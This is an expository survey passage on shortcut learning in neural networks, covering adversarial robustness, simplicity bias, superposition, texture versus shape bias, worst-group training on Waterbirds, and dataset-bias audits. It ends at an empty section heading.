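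The extra examples need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, a 2019 reply, proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in the same two-cloud problem. Later work has moved in this direction by training on artificial images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used 300 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training photographs. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, compared with the previous record of 71% on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

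Scale alone won't close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on different amounts of data, fitted formulas to the results and extrapolated. The predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips at the time. Their own record-setting network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

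They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, and attacks on robust networks are known to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary ones. But if the estimate is about right, a classifier that always agreed with people would score 90% on this test, and would lose the last ten points only because the perturbation budget lets attacks change what an image shows.

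Gains since then have been modest. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal activity. The step raised one leading network's accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%. Accuracy under PGD is usually somewhat higher than under AutoAttack, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 74% figure.

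Ordinary and robust accuracy have risen together since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% and 45.8% respectively. Much of the early loss of ordinary accuracy was therefore avoidable with more data and larger networks, as the results of Schmidt and colleagues suggest. Some of the loss remains. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers had ordinary accuracies between 82% and 94%, compared with 99.44% for a reference model without robust training. It is still unknown whether the remaining gap depends on patterns that no robust classifier could use, as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

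### Simple cues first

In the problems above, the statistics of the data determine what an ideal learner does. Real training also happens over time, so a network may settle on one cue before finding a better one. Networks tend to rely on the simplest features that reduce the training error. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias and usually cite a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues for it. The star-and-moon network, which used position instead of shape, is a plausible example.

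LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved such a preference for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. Every input is a list of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they agree, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone is correlated with the label. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining entries are random.

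When a network starts with tiny random weights, the gradient is much larger for the third entry's weight than for the weights that encode the XOR rule. The gradient on each weight depends on how well its entry alone correlates with the label among the inputs that activate the unit. The third entry has this correlation from the first step, while the first entry's correlation is zero on average, except to the extent that the unit already happens to respond to the second. With 100 entries and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, the initial gradient towards the XOR rule is therefore roughly ten times smaller.

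The network's reliance on the spurious cue then grows exponentially, because each hidden unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight, and growth in one speeds up growth in the other. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, their loss is close to zero and learning slows, but the network has barely begun to learn the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that at this stage accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the cue is right and to 0% where it is wrong. By then the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious cue.

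This matches what people observe when networks are accurate on average and worse than guessing on the exceptions. It also accounts for shortcuts unrelated to adversarial examples, because a small change cannot reverse an entry of $+1$ or $-1$. However, the theorem only covers two-layer networks trained on fresh examples in every batch, with a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. It describes the network after a set number of steps, not where it would end up. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a constant share of exceptions, the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the spurious cue in a separate group of units.

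### A shortcut that helped

The experiments in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) seem at first to contradict the XOR result. The researchers trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share $r$ of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, so at $r=0.5$ it was no better than chance. They tested each network on 2,048 lists for which the shortcut was wrong, and counted a run as a success if the network classified them all correctly at any check during training.

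The table shows the success rate over 30 runs. An attention head is one of the parallel components a transformer layer uses to select the items to combine.

| Network | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.7$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A more reliable shortcut kept the one-layer networks from learning the intended rule, as one would expect, but made the two-layer networks more likely to learn it. The result was similar when the shortcut was the first number in the list instead of the largest.

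Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut helps by becoming saturated. Once the network handles most examples confidently, those examples stop contributing to the gradient, and the exceptions dominate further learning. In the two-layer, two-head networks at $r=0.9$, the gradient from the exceptions was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the rest. But the ratio was also nearly 9 in one-layer, one-head networks, none of which learned the rule, so saturation can't be sufficient. They say that their evidence for the mechanism is only correlational.

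The zero at $r=0.5$ is more informative than the 77%, because that training set has no useful shortcut that could have kept the network from learning the rule. Finding the parity of a sum is hard for gradient descent because no single number gives any indication of the answer. An imperfect cue may give training somewhere to start. A variant with three classes supports this reading. There the shortcut is uninformative when it is right a third of the time, and the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 0% of runs at that point. They succeeded in 90% of runs when it was right half the time and 93% when it was right only 15% of the time, so departures from chance helped in either direction.

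The two papers agree better than their titles suggest. At $r=0.9$, a tenth of the examples are exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the network to learn the rule eventually when this share is constant, as it is here. Chou and Hoang also trained for 15,000 passes over the same data. The papers still differ on balanced data, since the XOR network learns best from it and the two-layer parity networks did worst on it.

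These results are weak grounds for leaving shortcuts in training data. The intended rule in the parity task has no exceptions, so a network can only get the last tenth of its training examples right by finding the rule or by memorising them. Labels for photographs rarely follow a rule so exactly. Success was also fragile. With stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 best-placed networks reached perfect accuracy at some point, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut. Chou and Hoang tested the balanced proportions that reweighting methods aim for, but not the usual remedy itself, which is to give more weight to rare groups of examples.

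### More features than dimensions

A network layer with 20 units can store 20 features without overlap if their directions are all at right angles to each other. It can store many more if the directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. For example, three features in a plane can point 120 degrees apart. Activating one of them then also shifts the readings for the other two, which is called interference. As long as few features are active at a time, the interference stays small and the network can filter it out.

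An attacker can make many features active at once. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising each of the 50 by 0.05 raises the target by 0.25 in total, although each contributes only 0.005. This is the earlier argument about linear classifiers, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in a network that squeezes 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to restore them:

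$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}Wx+b\big).$$

The matrix $W$ has one column per feature, and the overlap between two columns is the interference between those features. The network packs in more features when they are rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition. They trained 30 networks on data of different density and attacked each with changes of up to 10% of the input's average size. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except at a stage where features sit in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which causes little harmful interference.

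They also tested whether the causation runs the other way by training the same kind of network adversarially. It stored fewer features per dimension than an ordinary network trained on the same data. Among the networks they compared in detail, the ordinary ones had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained ones.

Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They could test only how robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in such a network. Nobody can measure it directly either, since that would require a list of the network's true features. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few components at a time, and treated high reconstruction error as a sign of superposition. The error was lower for networks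 trained to withstand larger attacks.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the lower reconstruction error except reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training confines the activations to fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis claim that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and suspect that it may be the main one. The toy networks support the claim that it is one cause, but only for networks of that kind.

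### What superposition predicts about attacks

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim less and test it in more detail. They show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their toy network must name the class with the most evidence in its favour, after passing the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads off classes $j$ and $k$, the most efficient change from $j$ to $k$ is

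$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

The attacker should therefore also alter the evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how far their directions overlap with the difference between $k$ and $j$. Such a change looks arbitrary to a person. The changes that PGD found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. This agreement is largely to be expected, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which is nearly what PGD follows anyway. The toy problem is useful mainly because the researchers could recompute the true class after each attack and confirm that it had not changed.

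Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. They varied the correlations between features in the data. When the data let networks arrange their features differently, an attack on one network fooled another 5% of the time. As the arrangements became more alike, the rate rose to 98%. On this account, attacks transfer because similar data lead networks to pack features in similar ways. Ilyas and colleagues had explained transfer by shared features alone. The new account could also explain attacks that work on only one network, like those Nakkiran constructed, since two networks might store the same features with different overlaps.

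Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in vision transformers, mostly after inserting a narrow layer that forced the classes to overlap. Ordinary networks often have such a bottleneck. ResNet18, for example, represents 1,000 ImageNet classes in 512 dimensions before its final layer. But a CIFAR-10 classifier with hundreds of dimensions for ten classes doesn't have to overlap them, and it is still brittle. Either its brittleness comes from interference between features in earlier layers, which these measurements don't cover, or it has another cause.

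Even if attacks exploit interference, it is unclear why adversarial training should reduce the number of features a network stores. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that the network discards the non-robust ones. Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features, multiplying 30 of them by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four levels of sparsity. At the two highest levels, an ordinarily trained network kept all 100.

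The set-up nearly guarantees the perfect match. Elimadi allowed attacks of 10% of the average input size, which is about 1 in these data, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. Such an attack is more than enough to erase or invert any faint feature, and the network gained almost nothing by restoring them because its loss depends on squared errors. The task also has no labels. Elimadi's faint features are of little value to the network, unlike the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which are faint but useful to a classifier. The experiment therefore does not test whether adversarial training makes a network give up features it would otherwise need.

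## Experiments with planted and conflicting cues

Experiments on real photographs can offer much of the control that toy problems do. An experimenter picks a cue, such as the background or the surface texture, decides how often it matches the label, and then tests a network on images where the cue and label conflict. Pfungst tested Clever Hans in the same way.

Some experimenters plant a cue in the training data, so they know exactly how well that shortcut predicts the label. Others leave the training data unchanged and build test images in which two ordinary cues indicate different classes.

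### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested two competing accounts of how convolutional networks classify images. The first, which was widely accepted, was that they combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole shapes. The second was that they rely on texture, which would explain why they still classified images well after researchers had destroyed the overall shape.

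In the researchers' simpler tests, networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. These results were hard to interpret because such pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. The researchers therefore used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, choosing only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

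The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 (50 layers) | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture is a good basis for classifying ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show large shapes. Its top five guesses included the right class for 70.0% of the photographs. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicated the class. When trained and tested on the repainted images, the patch network scored 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 scored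 79.0%. This training also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so its architecture doesn't force it to classify by texture.

Unlike the water behind a bird, the texture of an elephant's skin is part of the animal. A network that relies on it is therefore not using a spurious feature, even though people rely on a different cue.

### How training images affect the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the source of the preference for texture. They trained networks from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. The cleanest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so the researchers looked for the cause in ImageNet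 training.

Part of the cause was a routine step called random cropping. During training, engineers cut out a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarge it. Such a crop may show a dog's fur without its outline. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then kept random crops but added other changes to the training images one after another:

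| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

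Shape bias more than tripled, but it is a poor measure of how well these networks recognise shapes. Colour distortion alone accounts for most of the improvement on sketches, which contain little texture. The last three steps raised shape bias by another 26 points but left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged and lowered ImageNet accuracy by nearly five points.

Networks that classify images by texture also contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the shape in cue-conflict images from the activity in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. It was right 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A texture answer therefore doesn't show that the network failed to detect the shape.

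### Disputes over the measure

The shape-bias ratio doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. For example, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because the ordinary ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues matched the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, so the ratio leaves out two-fifths of its answers.

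Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise the intended shapes and textures in the images. They asked 88 participants to identify them and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the original cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes and 0.29 on textures. People may therefore have chosen the shape so often in 2018 partly because they couldn't make out the texture.

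The list of permitted answers also affects the result. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the benchmark's shorter list, they identified the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. These averages imply a shape bias of about 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one.

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that uses separate images for shape and texture and scores each cue by how high the right class ranks among all labels. This solves the problem with the ratio. But the shape images come from classes such as clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images from classes such as strawberries and brain corals, so the two scores cannot show which cue would decide the answer for a single object.

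Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections. In the cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They tested 20 people and several networks on photographs from 16 categories, and measured how much of its original accuracy each kept when a cue was removed.

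When Burgert and colleagues smoothed the texture in photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% of theirs. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

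The figures do not fully support that conclusion. In the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The difference between 80% and 28% therefore partly reflects how much of each cue the filter and the shuffle removed. Shuffling also creates sharp edges where the pieces meet, and these edges could cause errors by themselves. The comparison with people is sounder because people and networks were shown the same images.

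The results from 2018 and 2025 are compatible. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that cue-conflict images measure which cue dominates when two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that can identify most objects from either shape or texture, but gives texture slightly more weight, would choose texture in nearly every conflict and still lose little accuracy when texture is removed.

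Newer networks are closer to people in the suppression test. With the 6-by-6 shuffle, a ResNet-50 trained by a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. Most of the improvement over the older network's 28% therefore came without a change of architecture. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, those trained on images paired with text matched people most closely. However, a model's preference can depend on the test images. Wolff and colleagues made a large image-and-text model rely more on shape just by blurring its input.

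### Four groups of birds

Waterbirds is a benchmark with a planted cue. Sagawa and colleagues built it in 2019 by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images.

Bird type and background together define four groups. An example with invented numbers, in which 98% of the backgrounds match, shows why researchers report accuracy for each group:

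| Group | Test images | Network A: correct | Network B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 4,900 | 4,851 (99%) | 4,508 (92%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 10 (10%) | 85 (85%) |
| Landbirds on water | 100 | 20 (20%) | 90 (90%) |
| Landbirds on land | 4,900 | 4,851 (99%) | 4,508 (92%) |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,732 (97.3%) | 9,191 (91.9%) |

Network A has the higher average by more than five points, yet it misclassifies nine out of ten waterbirds on land. The two small groups make up 2% of the images, so even complete failure on both would lower the average by only two points. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group figures, here 10% for network A and 85% for network B. Researchers need enough images in each small group to measure it precisely. With 100 images, the standard error of a 10% score is three points, but with two images the only possible scores are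 0%, 50% and 100%.

Real networks can show a similar gap. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained an ordinary network on Waterbirds and measured 88.8% average accuracy but 32.2% in the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. They trained all their networks from scratch, so their figures are not comparable with those from studies that use networks pretrained on a large image collection.

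### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which small groups contribute very little. Sagawa and colleagues proposed minimising the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. In practice, their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), gives every group a weight and increases the weights of groups with a high loss.

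This method can fail when a large network memorises the few images in the small groups. The training loss on those images then falls almost to zero, even if the network does badly on new images from the same groups, so giving them more weight makes hardly any difference. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong weight decay and stopped training early. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant. This term is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

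*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports earlier findings that Group DRO considerably improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, celebrity portraits and a language task when the true groups are known. On Waterbirds, this means someone must already suspect the background and label it in every training and validation image.

### Classifiers that model the whole image

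Li and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such knowledge. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, and it can often get this right from the background alone. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$, the probability of the image given each label, so during training it has to account for the bird as well as the water. To classify an image, it picks the label with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$.

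For images, the researchers used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They add random noise $\epsilon$ to an image, producing a noisy version $x_t$, and have the model estimate the noise once for each possible label. The label with the smallest average error is the answer:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big].$$

Generative and ordinary classifiers were compared on five benchmarks. In the table, "hard" accuracy is measured on a hospital absent from the training data for Camelyon17, on the worst region at a later time for FMoW, and on the worst group for the other three.

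| Benchmark | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: hard | Generative: average | Generative: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

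The generative classifiers had the best hard accuracy on all five benchmarks, even compared with three correction methods that don't use group labels. But on CelebA, simply balancing the classes reached 68.9%, within half a point of the generative classifiers. On CivilComments, the improvement came with a drop of almost 11 points in average accuracy.

The generative classifiers' large gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is about what their higher average accuracy would predict. Li and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were more accurate overall but fell on the same line as ordinary classifiers. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary classifiers with the same average accuracy, which is better evidence that they depend less on the spurious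 feature.

A control experiment on CivilComments links that advantage to the training objective. The researchers trained three networks of the same design and size. The network trained to predict the label from the text had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and the one trained to do that and also generate text had 35.4%. The one trained to generate text given the label reached 61.4%. Learning to model the text helped only when the network also used its model of the text to classify.

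Li and colleagues also built a toy problem to test which features generative classifiers favour. The intended feature was the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the spurious feature had the right sign 90% of the time. A simple generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the researchers raised the noise to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and hard examples. By my arithmetic, the intended feature would still have had the right sign 95% of the time.

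Generative classifiers thus favour features that vary little within a class. These may not be the intended features, since a hospital's stain colour can vary less than a tumour's appearance. On Waterbirds, the classifiers still scored 17 points lower in the worst group than on average. The paper's title therefore overstates its results, which show that these classifiers often depend less on a shortcut but don't reliably avoid it.

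### Correction methods with very little data

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. They used faces, medical images and an artificial dataset called Squares, in which the brightness of a small square is the intended feature and the brightness of the background is the planted cue. In the symmetric version of each dataset, the four groups made up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the images. Each 1% group had only eight of the 800 training images, plus two for validation.

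Ordinary validation was badly misleading under these conditions. On tissue images from two hospitals with different stain colours, an uncorrected 18-layer network reached 99.0% validation accuracy, but on a test set with groups of equal size it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group.

Group DRO and retraining only the last layer mostly brought small gains. The researchers also tested three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue and removes it. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label.

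The table gives worst-group accuracy, with correct group labels given to the methods that need them. In the asymmetric tissue set, only one group is rare. Follicles is a set of microscope images with a natural bias.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
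| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of nine comparisons, but it had advantages. Its teacher, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the planted correlation. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that already classified nearly all its training images correctly. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. No method was reliable in every case, and the researchers often had no sound basis for choosing settings because they had only two validation images per small group.

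Delzer and Bender then replaced the correct group labels with labels from Lapuschkin and colleagues' method, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions a network relies on. The method worked well on Squares. On the smiling faces, where the cue was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images it assigned to one small group belonged there. On blond hair, it gave no usable labels.

### One cue removed

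Some of these clusters corresponded to cues that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, the method found a black bar across a few pictures, all from one class. In the blond-hair set, it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender, the intended cue. The group accuracies for this set separate the portraits by gender alone, so a corrected network could improve in every group by relying on background colour.

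A high worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a network no longer depends much on the cue that defines the groups, but not that it has learned what a waterbird or a tumour is. The same limit applies to the generative classifiers, because their Waterbirds score tests only for reliance on the background. Squares is the exception because only two features of its images predict the label in training, so a network that is right 88.3% of the time in the worst group must be using the brightness of the small square.

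Experiments with planted cues also can't show how often natural data offer a shortcut. The experimenters chose a cue that agreed with the label 98% of the time and left eight exceptions per group, and a network trained on other data may never encounter such conditions. The Follicles dataset is closer to a natural case. The task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are usually larger, and size alone would correctly classify 82% of the images. The uncorrected network scored 84.5% on the test set and 48.1% in the worst group, where the size rule would have scored zero, so the network used size along with something else. Delzer and Bender chose this dataset because they already knew about its bias, so it gives no estimate of how common such biases are.

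## Dataset audits and newly collected test sets

To find cues that nobody planted, researchers have to audit ordinary datasets. In one kind of audit, they train a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If two datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance. In another kind, they collect new test images by the original procedure and check whether networks classify them as accurately as the old ones.

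### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a linear classifier to identify which of twelve popular datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

Much of this is unsurprising, because some of the datasets were meant to contain street scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore tested a classifier on only the cars, cropped from five of the datasets. It still identified the source dataset for 61% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 showed cars mostly from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

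To test whether these differences affect recognition, they then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks images with cars above those without. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own datasets and 27.5 on the others.

A lower score elsewhere could also mean that the other test sets are harder. Comparing classifiers on the same test set rules this out. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while the five trained on other datasets averaged 29.4. Easy test sets can also hide a bias by making a classifier appear to generalise well. A person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on average elsewhere, but two of the other test sets were very easy. On one of them, Caltech-101, it scored 76.7, and the classifier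 trained on Caltech-101 scored 99.6.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes of dataset bias. Dataset makers select certain kinds of image, photographers tend to take similar pictures of a given object, and annotators may use different words for the same thing. The fourth cause, which they thought was the most neglected, is the choice of images that do not show the object. If those images cover a narrow range of other things, a car detector may never be trained to tell a car from a bus. When they added images without the object from all six datasets to the tests, performance fell by about 20% on three of the datasets.

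### Three collections from the web

Datasets have grown much larger since 2011, but they still have peculiarities that a neural network can recognise. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this with three collections: YFCC, which has 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which has 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, which has a billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Liu and He trained a convolutional network on a million images from each to identify which collection an image came from. When tested on 10,000 other images from each, the network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

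The task does not require a powerful network. AlexNet, from 2012, reached 77.8%, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty researchers averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

Liu and He's experiments imply that the network found regularities that run through each collection, rather than just memorising its training images. As a control, they divided images from YFCC at random into three pretend datasets, which a network could tell apart only by memorising the images. With 1,000 images in each, a network learned the training labels perfectly but classified new images at chance. With 100,000 in each, it could no longer learn even the training labels. In the real task, the network did better on new images when it had more training images, and when those images were randomly cropped or otherwise altered to make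 them harder to memorise. With 10,000 images per collection, such alterations raised accuracy from 43.2% to 72.4%.

Liu and He repeated the experiment with all twenty ways of choosing three datasets from a group of six. Accuracy was above 80% in all but the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which were both taken from Common Crawl. Those four scores lie between 63% and 72%, close to the 67% that a network would score if it always recognised the third dataset but could not tell these two apart. The network seems to be picking up where the images came from, so it has trouble when two collections share a source.

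### Faint traces or visible content

A classifier might identify which dataset an image came from by its content, such as the objects and scenes it shows, or by technical traces, such as how the dataset's makers compressed the files. Liu and He tried to rule out technical traces by damaging all the images before training and testing. Accuracy was 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with strong random noise, and 68.4% after they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

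These figures show that a network can identify the dataset without fine technical traces. Like the results from training on filtered images, they leave open whether a network trained on undamaged images uses such traces.

*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) provides direct evidence that the datasets differ in content. YFCC leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, which fits what users upload to Flickr. CC and DataComp contain more advertisements, infographics and other digital graphics. DataComp images show the fewest different objects, possibly because its makers kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show one main object. A filter based on an older dataset can pass that dataset's bias on to a new one.

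The network also learned something about objects while learning to identify which dataset an image came from. Liu and He froze a network trained on the three collections and fitted a linear classifier to its internal activity. The classifier correctly identified 27.7% of ImageNet photographs across 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% when the network had random parameters. Networks trained without labels by standard methods reached 68.0% and 76.7%. Identifying datasets is therefore a poor way to learn about objects, but a network that relied only on file compression would probably not have reached 27.7%.

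Dataset bias does not by itself give a network a shortcut for recognising objects. If every training image comes from YFCC, the network cannot use an image's source to decide whether it shows a cow. The bias does harm when the collection leaves out some kinds of image, so that the network never trains on them, or when a property that varies within the collection correlates with the label.

### What the camera leaves behind

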